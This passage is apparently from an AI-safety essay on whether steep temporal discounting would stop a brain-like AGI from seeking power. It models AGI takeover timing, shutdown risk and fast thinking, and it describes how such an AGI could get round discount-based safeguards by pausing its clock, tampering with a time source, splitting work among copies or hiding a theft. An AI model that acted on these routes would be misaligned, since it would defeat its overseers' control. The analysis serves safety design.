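Duan, Wu and Sun's *Do the powerful discount the future less?* also found that a sense of power reduced discounting, in an experiment, a survey of employees and a repeat of the experiment. The survey alone can't show whether power or patience came first, since patient employees may be more likely to win influence. And a brief role in an experiment is very different from decades in charge of a city's bridges, so neither study shows how much real power would change someone over a career.

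If the effect is real and lasting, some powerful people may be patient only because they are powerful. Their patience would then be poor evidence that gaining power requires it. Becoming more patient with power would also be a bad trait to copy into an AGI. The AGI would be impatient while it had little influence, when developers tested it, and would become more patient as it gained resources and people came to depend on it.

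### What can exceptional people prove?

Differences in patience between powerful people and everyone else are small and don't all point the same way. People with ordinary discount rates do found companies and win elections, so the objection succeeds against human-style impatience. Large differences would have given the proposal some support, but even then developers would have needed to make an AGI less patient than the most patient people, not just copy the average.

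If people discount future rewards with a half-life of about ten years when they plan their lives, their careers show very little about whether an AGI with a half-life of one day would seek long-range power. With exponential discounting, a reward five years away keeps about 70% of its weight at a ten-year half-life, but less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰ at a one-day half-life. Nobody in these studies discounted nearly that steeply, so none of the founders or politicians is an example of someone seeking power despite such steep discounting.

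Most people never seek great power, but this is weak evidence that human-like discount rates would keep an AGI's ambitions modest. Impatience may have little to do with why people don't seek power. Many have no realistic chance of it, don't want it, or care about others too much to do what it would take. Laws and rivals also stop many of those who try. An AGI could have more opportunities and fewer of these restraints.

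The objection has a similar weakness, because Moses was a rare exception who shows only that great ambition is possible in a human brain. How much that matters depends on how developers build and copy AGIs. Suppose that one in every 10,000 brain-like designs with human-style impatience would turn out as ambitious as Moses. Among a million people who differ from one another as much as those designs do, about 100 would be that ambitious, and they would often obstruct one another. If a company instead makes a million copies of one design, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all of them would be that ambitious, and otherwise none would be. The average number is 100 in both cases, but a million ambitious copies with the same goals could cooperate in a way that 100 rivals could not.

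Selection would make long-range power-seeking more likely. Developers would probably try many designs and keep the ones that did best at long, difficult projects, such as running a business. Voters, investors and employers choose among people in much the same way, which is one reason the people at the top aren't typical. An AGI selected this way might resemble a successful founder more than an average person. A single exceptional human could therefore be a fair warning about a widely copied AGI, even though that person is a poor guide to how most people behave.

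### Institutions without patient members

An organization can last much longer than anyone in it plans ahead, so organizations that last for generations don't necessarily show that people can be extremely patient. Moses lost control of the Triborough authority in 1968, when it became part of New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority. More than forty years after his death, the Triborough authority still runs seven bridges and two tunnels, and in 2023 it collected over $2.4 billion in tolls from 335 million vehicles. Its roughly 1,600 employees don't need to share his ambitions. They get regular pay, follow rules that earlier employees wrote, and hand over their jobs when they leave.

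Investors in such an organization don't all need to be patient either. A thirty-year project doesn't require any one person to wait thirty years, because someone who buys a thirty-year bond can sell it next year to somebody else, who can sell it again the year after. Each owner needs a good enough return while they hold it and confidence that another buyer will come along. This has limits, because an investor who discounts at 45% a year will demand a return that few bridges could provide.

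Governments finish long projects in a similar way. Cowley's *The Professor Will See You Now* gives the example of a footpath around the whole coast of England, which took 18 years and seven prime ministers to complete. Each prime minister only had to leave the project running.

Long-lived institutions are therefore much weaker evidence of human patience than they first appear, which removes some of the objection's best examples. They also show why steep discounting in each AGI might not be enough to curb long-range power-seeking. A company could employ thousands of AGIs that cared only about the next hour and reward them hourly for work that helped it grow. If its rules directed part of each year's profits into expansion, the company could keep gaining power for decades even if none of its AGIs planned more than an hour ahead.

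## Can immediate rewards make an agent accumulate power without caring about the future?

The AGIs in that company depend on someone else to reward them every hour. An AGI might not need this, because its own reward function could reward each gain in power as it happens, or its value function could score a plan highly as soon as the AGI thinks of it. In either case the reward or the high score comes immediately, so steep discounting may do little to curb power-seeking.

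### When power itself is the reward

Suppose an AGI's reward function gives it one unit of reward whenever its company's bank balance rises by $1,000, and takes one away whenever the balance falls by $1,000. The AGI discounts exponentially with a half-life of a minute. If it can keep finding deals that take a minute and earn $1,000 each, it will keep making them, and in a year it will earn more than $500 million without looking more than a minute ahead.

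But this AGI wouldn't pay $1,000 now for $1 million tomorrow, because at this half-life a thousandfold gain is worth waiting only about ten minutes for. Discounting therefore limits the AGI to gains it can reach through steps that are each rewarded quickly. That would severely limit a business that has to build a factory before it can sell anything. It would matter much less in trading or in winning people over, where small gains come all the time and often make the next one easier.

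Mice and jays are a useful test, because they discount food within seconds and yet gain things that pay off much later.

### Rank in mice

High rank gives an animal faster access to food and priority in mating. Fan, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of losing rank in *Neural mechanism underlying depressive-like state associated with social status loss*. They ranked mice in groups of four by having two at a time meet head-on in a narrow tube, where one had to back out. They then blocked the exit behind the lower-ranking mice, so that the top mouse lost ten contests a day for four days. It fell to the bottom of its group and held a warm spot on an ice-cold floor for less time than before.

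The losses seem to have been unpleasant right away. When the researchers put top mice in a particular chamber just after five forced losses, the mice later avoided that chamber. They didn't avoid it after losses they had reason to expect. The lateral habenula is a brain region that responds to bad outcomes and can inhibit dopamine neurons. During forced losses, its activity rose when a lower-ranking mouse pushed and again at the moment of defeat. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a negative reward prediction error, meaning the outcome was worse than the mouse expected.

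A mouse that pushes back to avoid this feeling protects its rank and months of better access to food, without having to think that far ahead. The study doesn't show that rank itself is an innate reward, since the mice could have learned that winning leads to other good things, but neither explanation requires foresight.

Winning may work in a similar way. In *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2* (Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues, 2026), aggressive male mice could press a lever that opened a door five seconds later and let in a younger, subordinate male to fight. Over a week the mice pressed more often and more quickly, so the chance to fight was a reward in itself. *The loser's brain*, a summary of research at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, reports that mice that have won contests become more dominant in later ones,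 and suggests that they probably learn this from reward. In this way, a mouse could rise through a hierarchy one contest at a time.

### Hoarding in jays

Pinyon jays, which belong to the crow family, hide up to 25,000 pine nuts each autumn and retrieve them in winter. Stevens, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), in *The domain specificity of intertemporal choice in pinyon jays*, offered 12 of these birds one food pellet immediately or three after a delay. On average, the birds chose the two options equally often when the delay was eight seconds. A bird maximizing its food per minute would have waited up to about a minute for the larger reward, because a 30-second pause followed each choice.

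Jays hide nuts that they may not eat for 90 days, even though they discount future rewards steeply. If they discount exponentially, a reward's value to them halves with about every five seconds of delay, so a nut that a jay will eat in 90 days is worth practically nothing to it. Even if they discount hyperbolically, the nut keeps only about a two-millionth of its value.

In a second experiment, Stevens and colleagues gave half the birds ten hours of light a day instead of 14, to imitate autumn. These birds hid an average of 12.8 nuts per session, against 5.5 for the others, but were no more willing to wait for pellets. Twelve birds are too few to rule out a weak link between hoarding and patience, but the hoarding didn't depend on the kind of patience the pellet task measures.

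Hiding food doesn't seem to depend on foresight either. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* (Thom and Clayton, 2014) found that another kind of jay hid about five worms whether it could get them back after seven minutes or only after 26 hours. The birds either hadn't learned how long the delays were or didn't care. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper show that scrub-jays keep hiding food even when they gain nothing by it. The birds do have some foresight, since they can store the food they will want three and a half hours later instead of the food they want now. Thom and Clayton suggest that for longer delays the birds may rely on a simple drive to hide food.

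Such a drive could evolve because birds that hid food survived more winters. A designer could accidentally produce a similar drive by rewarding an AGI for collecting things that are useful later, such as money, data or computing power. An AGI could find many more ways to satisfy this sort of drive than a jay, which does little to prepare for winter besides hiding food. A steep discount would still limit the AGI to those that bring reward quickly.

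### The sweater upstairs

In the other route, what the AGI wants really is far away, but the idea of getting it has a high value now. Byrnes's sweater example, from *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, shows step by step how this could work:

1. The idea "I'll go put on my cozy sweater" comes to mind, and the value function gives it a high score because sweaters have felt good before.
2. For the next thirty seconds nothing good happens. The brainstem has no evidence of its own about how things are going, so it accepts the value function's score, and the person keeps walking.
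3. The sweater goes on. The brainstem detects warmth and softness, and replaces the score with a signal of its own.
4. If that signal differs from the score, the value function corrects itself. The idea of the sweater is still in mind, so the correction applies to the idea directly, in a single step.

The person's view changes as they climb the stairs, but Byrnes argues that the value function's most important input, the idea, stays the same. While the brainstem accepts the score, the score is also its own learning target, so there is no error to correct and the idea's value doesn't fall.

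Thinking about something can also be rewarding in itself. In an earlier post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes someone who is low on salt and thinks of eating a salty cracker. The brainstem sends a positive reward for the thought, before the person eats anything. If an AGI's reward function did the same for thoughts of money or victory, the AGI would get that reward immediately, so steep discounting would not reduce it.

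A plan to take over a company is a harder case, because the AGI has never carried out such a plan or received the reward at the end. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes suggests that the value function scores a new idea by matching parts of it to old ones. "I will have more money" and "people will do what I ask" could each have gained a high score in situations where the reward followed within seconds. A ten-year plan made of such parts might then score well, even if every reward the AGI had experienced arrived within a minute.

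### What a discount per moment does to an idea

We can work out what happens if designers add a discount for every moment on the stairs. Let V be the value of the sweater idea, R the reward at the end, n the number of moments spent waiting and γ the discount factor per moment. During each moment of waiting, the target for learning is now γV instead of V, which pulls the value down by (1 − γ)V. When the sweater goes on, the target is R, which pulls the value up by R − V. Learning settles where the pulls cancel out:

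V = R / (1 + n(1 − γ))

This is a hyperbola, although the discount applied at each moment is exponential. If the value function distinguished every stair, each would get its own value and the ordinary exponential formula would hold. If the designers discounted only the final step, from the reward to the idea, the wait would make no difference. The next table assumes that a moment lasts 0.3 seconds, as in one of Byrnes's examples, and that γ is 0.9, which gives a half-life of about two seconds.

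| Wait | Value if every moment is distinct | Value of one constant idea, discounted every moment | Value of one constant idea, discounted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.0027% of the reward | 9% | 90% |
| 10 minutes | less than 1 part in 10⁹¹ | 0.5% | 90% |
| A day | practically nothing | 0.0035% | 90% |

Designers who chose a discounting half-life of two seconds could still get an AGI that gives a reward ten minutes away half a percent of the weight it gives an immediate one.

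The calculation is a useful guide only for short plans. Nobody keeps one idea in mind for a whole day, so a person would have to return to a long plan after thousands of interruptions, which the sweater example doesn't cover.

### The next reward or the sum of all rewards

The sweater example has only one reward. When rewards keep coming, it matters whether the value function predicts their sum, as in AI textbooks, or something closer to the next one alone, as Byrnes suspects it does in the brain. If he stubs his toe and it hurts for 40 seconds, he doesn't remember it as twice as bad as 20 seconds of pain. He would expect to if the brain added up the pain moment by moment. He concedes that a sum could also explain this, with a more complicated reward function.

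Suppose a plan brings nothing for 30 days and then 10 units of reward every day forever. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the plan is worth about 740 units now. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth almost nothing. A prediction of only the next reward's size is 10 units, however long the wait and whether the reward comes once or every day after that.

An AGI that predicts only the next reward therefore wouldn't count the wait against a plan, which favors power-seeking. But power would also appeal to it much less, because the benefits of power usually last and it would count only the first of them. For example, it would prefer 11 units of reward once to 10 units a day forever.

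This second effect may not hold in Byrnes's full picture, where the brainstem's signal reflects how well things are going overall, including the animal's prospects. A reward function with a status drive might give a large reward immediately for a promotion, because high status tends to be useful for years. The lasting benefits of power would then still count despite a discount, because the reward for them comes with the promotion.

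This account of the brain is a hypothesis. Byrnes feels strongly that he is broadly right, but he says he has no "smoking-gun proof" and worked through the circuit in his head without simulating it. His earlier post on desires used the standard sum. The mouse recordings by Masset and colleagues count against the simplest version, because dopamine neurons responded less to smells that signaled longer waits. This may be because mice are worse than people at keeping a goal in mind, or because the brain discounts as well. An engineer could build the mechanism in either case.

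### Leaving out the dangerous drives

One reply to the first route is that designers choose the reward function, so they can leave out any drive for status or possessions. Byrnes agrees about status-seeking, which *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) lists with teenage angst and bloodlust among the human traits that an AGI probably shouldn't have.

Approval is a harder case. Byrnes argues that humans have an innate reward for believing that people they like think well of them, and that pride, honesty and helpfulness grow out of it. He sees no other way to give a brain-like AGI these virtues, so he wants to keep some version of the reward. But it also makes people want to impress others. An imaginary pessimist in his post warns that a superintelligence seeking admiration would brainwash humans into adoring it. A short half-life would rule that out if the brainwashing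 took months. It would not stop an AGI from flattering everyone it talked to, because flattery works within seconds, and the AGI could gain millions of loyal followers that way without planning to.

Curiosity poses a similar problem. Byrnes thinks an AGI may need an innate reward for learning new things to become capable at all, and knowledge helps with almost any goal. His extreme example is an AGI so curious about the digits of π that it covers the Earth with supercomputers to calculate more of them. An impatient AGI would keep taking any spare computer that immediately gave it new digits, even though it would not begin such a project for digits it would get much later. Byrnes would turn curiosity off once the AGI was intelligent enough, but he admits that developers might have to find the right moment by trial and error, on an AGI that might be trying to deceive them.

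### Discounting what the AGI imagines

For the second route, designers could make the AGI discount imagined outcomes by their expected delay. With a half-life of one minute, the sweater would keep about 71% of its value, while a plan that paid off in ten years would keep virtually none.

One weakness of steep discounting is that the AGI itself estimates when each plan will pay off, so it would tend to choose plans that it wrongly expected to pay off soon. Experience would quickly correct its estimates for short tasks, but it might pursue a ten-year plan for ten years before learning that its estimate was wrong.

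Another weakness is that this discount doesn't affect rewards for the thoughts themselves. Designers could avoid such rewards by making the reward function depend only on what the AGI does and what happens in the world. But Byrnes believes that such reward functions always produce badly misaligned AGIs, and that only rewards that also depend on what the AGI is thinking might avoid this. If he is right, designers would have to keep rewards for thoughts and discount each one according to when the imagined events would happen.

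A timer might work better than a forecast of how long a plan will take. In Byrnes's model of digestion, if the brain keeps predicting food and none arrives, the brainstem eventually overrules the prediction. He gives the same explanation for a therapist's story about standing terrified at the top of a ladder as a boy until, after about 15 minutes, his fear suddenly vanished. A designer could add a similar rule that sets a plan's score to zero if an hour passes without any real reward. The AGI would then drop long plans without needing a forecast. But the rule would fail if small rewards along the way kept resetting the timer, and a campaign for power could provide many such rewards.

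### Is the human desire for power innate?

Byrnes writes that he doesn't know whether genes give people a direct desire for power, influence or knowledge. He adds that people can also want these things as a means to something else, and that this second kind of desire is the harder problem to solve for AGI.

If the desire for power is mostly innate, steep discounting would do little to curb it, because each gain in power would be immediately rewarding, as winning a fight seems to be for an aggressive mouse. But designers could leave this drive out of an AGI, and the careers of ambitious people like Robert Moses would then be weak evidence of how it would behave.

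If people want power mostly as a means to other goals, there is no separate drive for power that designers could leave out of an AGI. Any AGI would want power if power served its other goals. A steep enough discount could curb that desire, but the careers of ambitious people would then suggest that discounting the future as steeply as humans do may not be enough.

An agent can also start out wanting something as a means and come to want it for its own sake. If money has regularly led to reward, the value function learns to assign a high value to the idea of money, and the AGI may then pursue money without thinking about what it will buy. This desire could develop even in an AGI that discounts the future very steeply, as long as gaining resources during training quickly led to reward, as it does in many video games.

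Developers could test why an AGI collects a resource by making the resource useless and watching whether the AGI keeps collecting it. An AGI that wanted the resource only as a means should stop as soon as it understood the change. A learned taste should fade once collecting stopped bringing rewards. An innate drive should persist, as it does in scrub-jays that keep burying food they never get back.

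## Does thinking faster than humans cancel out impatience?

An AGI with a half-life of one day doesn't look far ahead, but if it thinks much faster than a person, it can get a lot done in a day. Whether speed cancels out its impatience depends on which kind of time the discount follows. *Wall-clock time* is what an ordinary clock measures. *Subjective time* is measured by how much the agent thinks, so an AGI that thinks 100 times faster than a person lives through 100 subjective days in each ordinary one.

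### One plan on two clocks

Suppose a plan to gain power would take a person 10 years of thinking, plus 30 days of unavoidable waiting, perhaps for a factory to deliver machines. An AGI considering this plan thinks 100 times faster than a person and discounts exponentially with a half-life of one year.

The thinking takes 36.5 days of wall-clock time, and the whole plan takes about 67 days. The payoff keeps 88% of its weight after discounting, so the AGI will go ahead if the plan brings it 15% more than it could get now.

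In subjective time, the thinking takes 10 years and the 30 days of waiting count as 3,000 days, or just over eight years. The whole plan takes about 18 years, and discounting reduces its payoff to about three millionths of its original value. The AGI will go ahead only if the plan multiplies its reward by more than 300,000.

In general, if the thinking would take a person a time T, the waiting takes W, and the AGI thinks s times faster than a person, the delays are

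wall-clock delay = T ÷ s + W

subjective delay = T + s × W

At human speed the two clocks agree. As the AGI gets faster, they move apart:

| Speed of thought | Weight of the payoff, by wall-clock time | Weight of the payoff, by subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 10 times faster | 47% | 0.06% |
| 100 times faster | 88% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 times faster | 94% | about 2 parts in 10²⁸ |

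Speed therefore removes most of the effect of a wall-clock discount, although it can't raise the weight in this example above about 94%, because the 30-day wait remains. With a subjective discount, speed doesn't reduce the discounting due to thinking, which takes 10 subjective years at any speed, and it greatly increases the discounting due to waiting.

The choice between wall-clock and subjective time matters far less if the AGI discounts hyperbolically. If a reward's weight halves after a year, the payoff keeps 85% of its weight by wall-clock time and 5% by subjective time. A twentyfold gain would make the plan worthwhile even by subjective time.

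The clock an AGI discounts by also affects which investments are worthwhile. Reinvesting is worthwhile only if resources double in less than one discount half-life. If an AGI thinks 100 times faster than humans and discounts by subjective time, resources that double every week take 100 subjective weeks to double, so its half-life would have to be longer than that, which is nearly two subjective years.

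### Which clock would a brain-like AGI follow?

A discount in the rule that trains the value function would follow subjective time unless the designers prevented it. The rule applies the discount factor once per learning step, and an AGI that thinks 100 times faster completes 100 times as many steps in a day.

In the earlier sweater example, discounting at every moment of a 30-second climb left the idea of the sweater with 9% of the reward's value. If a robot climbs at the same pace but thinks 100 times faster, the climb takes 10,000 learning steps instead of 100, and the value falls to 0.1%.

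Thinking faster would therefore make an AGI with human-style discounting much more impatient in clock time. At 100 times human speed, the 52 days measured for the students in Shanghai would shrink to about 12 and a half hours. If the discount were exponential, it would then be steep enough to rule out most month-long takeovers, which it would not be at human speed.

If the AGI explicitly discounts later results when it compares plans, it would probably measure the delays in wall-clock time instead. It would forecast when each result is due and get most of its dates from calendars, contracts and other things people wrote.

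The risk of being shut down also accumulates in wall-clock time, whatever the designers choose. If humans have a 1% chance of shutting the AGI down on any given day, an AGI that thinks 100 times faster than humans faces a risk of only about 0.01% per subjective day. It can therefore do far more planning for the same risk of being shut down.

### When a month-long takeover takes four days

In the earlier example based on Saklakov's shutdown model, a 30-day takeover that brought only safety was worthwhile at a half-life of about 43 days or more. Suppose that about 26 of the 30 days are spent thinking. An AGI that thinks 100 times faster finishes the thinking in about six hours, so the takeover takes just over four days. It is then worthwhile at a half-life of about 15 days or more.

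If the takeover would also multiply the AGI's daily reward by 1,000, that half-life falls from three days to about 10 hours. Designers could easily miss this. A wall-clock half-life of one day would prevent such a takeover by an AGI running at human speed, but would no longer prevent it if someone moved the same AGI to hardware 100 times faster.

A subjective discount would partly correct for this, because faster hardware would shorten the half-life as well as the takeover. But for some plans it wouldn't shorten the two proportionally, and it might not shorten the half-life enough. The AGI with human-style discounting and a half-life of 12 and a half hours would still choose the four-day takeover for a thousandfold gain.

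### The 2011 forum exchange

*Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a 2011 forum post, described a hypothetical mind built like a brain but running a million times faster. Such a mind would live through a subjective year about every thirty seconds. Light would travel only 300 meters per subjective second, roughly the speed of a jetliner, and data from a distant website would take a subjective day or two to arrive. The post concluded that civilizations of fast minds would probably turn inward instead of exploring space, because each increase in speed would make distant projects less worthwhile relative to nearby uses of the same resources.

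One commenter objected that this seemed to tie discounting to subjective time. If so, an AI that could do a century's thinking in a day would care as little about tomorrow as people care about the next century. The commenter thought a machine's natural discount rate would depend instead on how long it expected to last and how far ahead it could predict better than by guessing. The post's author largely agreed, and replied that they hadn't intended to make that link.

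Neither of the commenter's two factors makes an agent less patient just because it thinks faster. An AGI that expects to run for 50 years has the same reason to care about next month however fast it thinks. But this view concerns the discount an agent would have if nobody chose one for it. Designers who want an impatient AGI can still tie its discount to subjective time, as long as they can keep it that way.

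Other commenters doubted that waiting would bother fast minds. One pointed out that they would also live for more subjective time, which might make up for their impatience. Another wrote that anyone bored of watching a bullet cross a room could "go to sleep for a few milliseconds". Another objection was that even if most fast minds lost interest in distant projects, a single one that kept its interest could expand without them. Subjective discounting in most AGIs would therefore not protect people from one that discounted by wall-clock time.

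### Stopping the clock

The remark about going to sleep points to a loophole in subjective discounting. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests that giving AIs short-term goals might well help prevent power-seeking, but warns that a time span short enough to be safe may stop being safe once an AI can do more in it. In a footnote, he adds a possibility raised by the AI researcher Carl Shulman, that an AI might find ways to stop and start its internal clock.

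If the AGI in the 10-year example could pause itself for the 30 days of waiting, the plan would take 10 subjective years instead of 18. The payoff's weight would rise roughly 300-fold, from three millionths to about a thousandth. The AGI wouldn't need to change its goals or its discount to do this, because under its existing discount a reward after 10 subjective years is already worth more than the same reward after 18.

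Computer programs often pause. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a language model as being in "temporal isolation" while it waits for a user's next message. The paper measures the model's own time in tokens, the words and parts of words it processes, so none of that time passes during the wait. The model can judge how long it waited only from clues in the next message.

But a paused AGI can't defend itself. With a 1% risk of shutdown each day, it would have about a 26% chance of never waking up from a 30-day pause. It could reduce the danger by leaving a simple program to watch for trouble and wake it. Or it could slow down to human speed, so that the 30 days would count as only 30 subjective days. That would save almost as much subjective time as a full pause.

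The loophole is larger if subjective time is just a number in the AGI's memory. If the AGI could freeze that number and keep thinking, it would avoid the discount on time spent thinking as well as time spent waiting.

The AGI might also pay someone else to wait. At an interest rate of 5% a year, $1 million due in 30 days is worth about $996,000 today. After its 10 subjective years of thinking, the AGI could sell the right to that money to a human investor and avoid more than eight subjective years of waiting at very little cost. This works only for rewards it can sell, which wouldn't include its future freedom from shutdown.

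### Using both clocks

Designers could close some of these gaps by discounting for both subjective and wall-clock time and multiplying the two weights. The wall clock would keep running during a pause, so pausing would no longer avoid the whole discount, and fast thinking would still count as subjective time. But the wall-clock half-life would have to be short to make much difference. If both half-lives were a year, the AGI that paused for 30 days would still give the payoff about 0.09% of its weight, compared with 0.1% under the subjective discount alone.

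A wall-clock discount also needs a reliable source of the time. Current AI agents often look up the time, but not always. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested agents based on language models when a user returned to a conversation after a break. Four systems that displayed their reasoning checked a clock in 157 of 168 responses when the user's message didn't give the date, but in only 30 of 168 when it did. A fifth system checked in only 1 of 42 responses when the date was missing. *AgentTime* (2026) tests whether agents can work for a requested length of time. It lets them use their usual tools and doesn't treat their reports about time as evidence of an internal clock.

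An AGI that relied on an outside clock might be able to tamper with it, or might be misled if someone else tampered with it. The radioactive-decay timer suggested for the oracle would protect the measurement of wall-clock time, but not the AGI's forecasts of how long its plans will take.

Subjective time is harder to define. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen argues that no known account of subjective duration makes it plausible that how long an experience feels affects how good or bad it is for someone. He adds that some plausible accounts suggest felt duration doesn't matter in itself. Designers can avoid this problem by counting something like processing steps, but they would still have to decide which copies' steps to count when an AGI divides its work among many copies.

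### How much faster could an AGI think?

The 2011 post based its millionfold speedup on a comparison of electronic circuits with neurons. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why such comparisons can mislead. The clock in a graphics chip ticks about a billion times a second, while synapses typically fire 1 to 100 times a second. But a language model has to do many calculations in sequence to produce each token. On the chips the post describes, an efficient matrix multiplication took at least 100 microseconds, and a typical model needed about 200 of them in a row. That made 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

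Hardware has since passed that limit. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times its standard speed. In the discussion under the older post, one participant estimated that 50 tokens a second was about 20 times as fast as a person can type, which would make 750 tokens a second about 300 times as fast. People think faster than they type, so this overstates the difference in thinking speed. Still, a hundredfold speedup seems more plausible now than when the post appeared.

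Another participant calculated that a chip with dedicated circuits for every connection in a large model could run about a million times faster than a brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as a single ordinary chip. The other side replied that signals could not cross that much silicon quickly enough, even at the speed of light, though neither side had a working design.

These figures are for language models, and nobody has built a brain-like AGI to measure. Byrnes expects one to be fast. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a single consumer graphics chip could run human-level AGI at human speed. He then imagines a more advanced system spending a day of real time, equal to "months or years of subjective time", learning a new field. At 100 times human speed, a day is a little over three subjective months, near the lower end of his range. He bases the hardware estimate on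 his opinions about what computations the brain performs, so it is much weaker evidence than a measured speed.

### A hundred agent-years in 88 hours

Developers can also fit more thinking into a day by running many copies of an AI at once. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that a smoothly moving fluid, pushed by a smooth force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Another model took 17 more hours to put the proof into a form a computer could check.

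If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of work in total. The true total is uncertain, partly because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run. The agents produced around 130 billion tokens, or about 41 per second each. That is slower than the 50 tokens per second in the older forum post, so the large amount of work came from the number of agents.

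If the discount half-life is a week of wall-clock time, a reward that arrives after 88 hours keeps about 70% of its weight. That would hardly deter an AGI that could plan a route to power in this way. Designers would need a half-life of less than nine hours to make it pass up a thousandfold gain after the same delay.

The effect of a subjective discount depends heavily on whether an agent counts its copies' time as well as its own. Suppose the half-life is a year and an agent's running time counts as its subjective time. If each agent counts only its own 88 hours, the reward keeps 99% of its weight. If each counts the combined 100 agent-years, the reward keeps less than one part in 10³⁰. An AGI that counted only its own time could therefore avoid most of the discount on a large project by handing parts of it to copies.

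The case is less alarming as evidence about brain-like AGI than it looks from the numbers, because the agents ran on a language model and people guided them. OpenAI's researchers gave them the solution to a related problem, passed useful ideas between groups and switched them to a better model during the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed over several years. It also gives an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars, so an AGI would need money or stolen computers to run that much computation.

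Many projects are also harder to divide than this one. A hundred agent-years spread over 10,000 agents isn't the same as one agent thinking for a century, because some ideas depend on earlier ones. The related problem about frictionless fluids took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or roughly seven months of combined running time. Both problems were mathematical, so the agents could test an idea without building a machine or getting anyone's permission.

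### Delays that thinking can't shorten

Taking over a company or a country would probably involve more waiting. Factories need time to make things, and people need time to vote, sign contracts or change their minds. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses this example to argue that even a superintelligence would often have to wait for experiments.

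Luuk also built a simulation in which agents try to gain new capabilities by testing ideas. More intelligent agents are better at choosing which idea to test next, but every agent takes the same time to test it. A test takes one unit of time in a setting meant to represent digital work, and 100 units in a setting meant to represent physical experiments. An agent that always chose the best idea available finished in 9.4 units in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one.

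In the simulation, testing takes time but thinking doesn't, so the agents in effect think infinitely fast. The result follows largely from that assumption and is little evidence of how long real experiments would take. Luuk describes the model as an illustration and acknowledges that automated laboratories might shorten experiments. An AGI could also run many experiments at once.

The same principle lets designers choose a wall-clock half-life without knowing how fast an AGI will think. If every route to a thousandfold gain includes at least 30 days of unavoidable waiting, a half-life under three days is short enough at any thinking speed. The hard part is finding the shortest wait on any route, including routes nobody has thought of. An estimate based on how long people take to gain power would be far too long if they spent most of that time thinking.

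Work that stays inside computers may involve very little waiting. Luuk's examples include automatic financial transfers and changes to cloud computing systems by someone with stolen passwords. If such a route took an hour, the half-life would have to be less than six minutes to make a thousandfold gain unattractive.

People can add delays on purpose. Luuk recommends compulsory waiting periods and independent approval for the most important actions. In the simulation's digital setting, a highly intelligent agent was 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one without added approval steps, and 2.8 times as fast with them. Such delays would work especially well against an AGI that discounts exponentially by wall-clock time. If a reward loses half its value to the AGI with each day of delay, a 30-day wait would cancel out a billionfold gain, however fast the AGI thinks.

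The same delays would deter an AGI much less if it discounts by subjective time and can pause itself. They also work only if the AGI cannot bypass the approval step. Luuk warns that companies have a commercial reason to weaken such steps, because they also slow legitimate work.

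## How would impatience change the way an AGI seeks power?

Even an AGI with a discounting half-life of a day might seek power if a takeover were quick or required almost no sacrifice. But it would have less reason than a patient AGI to wait for a better moment or to hold on to power it couldn't use soon. It would also have less reason to fear delayed punishment or keep a long-term agreement.

### Earlier and weaker attempts

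In the paperclip theft example, the patient AI waited until its developers trusted it, while the impatient one gave itself away. How long an AGI would wait depends on its discount half-life and on how quickly its chances of success improve.

Suppose an AGI's chance of a successful takeover starts at zero and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, as it learns more and people come to trust it. Waiting improves its odds but delays the payoff. Tannira and Bettencourt's rule for collecting a growing reward applies here, so the AGI should wait as long as its chance of success grows by a larger percentage each day than discounting takes off the payoff's value. With exponential discounting, the best time to act is after about 1.44 half-lives.

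| Half-life | Best day to try | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Day 1 or 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 week | Day 10 | 1% |
| 30 days | Day 43 | 4% |
| 1 year | Day 527 | 53% |
| 10 years | Day 1,000 | 100% |

These figures assume that a successful takeover brings its reward immediately and that a failed one leaves the AGI no worse off. If the AGI would lose all its ordinary reward by failing and multiply that reward by 1,000 by succeeding, it would wait at most one more day. In Saklakov's model, by contrast, even a patient AGI that would gain from a takeover acts immediately, because its chance of success never improves and waiting only gives humans more time to shut it down.

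The AGI with a discount half-life of a week tries to seize power when it has a 99% chance of failing. If people notice the attempt, they learn that the AGI is dangerous while they can still stop it. The AGI with a half-life of ten years gives no warning for almost three years, and by then it is certain to succeed.

However, a warning helps only if people act on it. If developers responded to each failure by releasing another AGI of the same kind, there would be an even chance of at least one successful takeover within 69 attempts. A failed attempt could also do a lot of damage. Although impatience gives an AGI less reason to wait, it doesn't necessarily make lying less useful, since an AGI that steals something at noon still gains from hiding the theft until evening.

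### Giving up power after use

Carlsmith suggests that short-sighted agents are more likely than others to give up a kind of power once they are done with it, rather than try to keep it for a very long time. For example, if an AGI's only task is to finish a calculation by midnight and it seizes a thousand computers to do so, it has no use for them after midnight.

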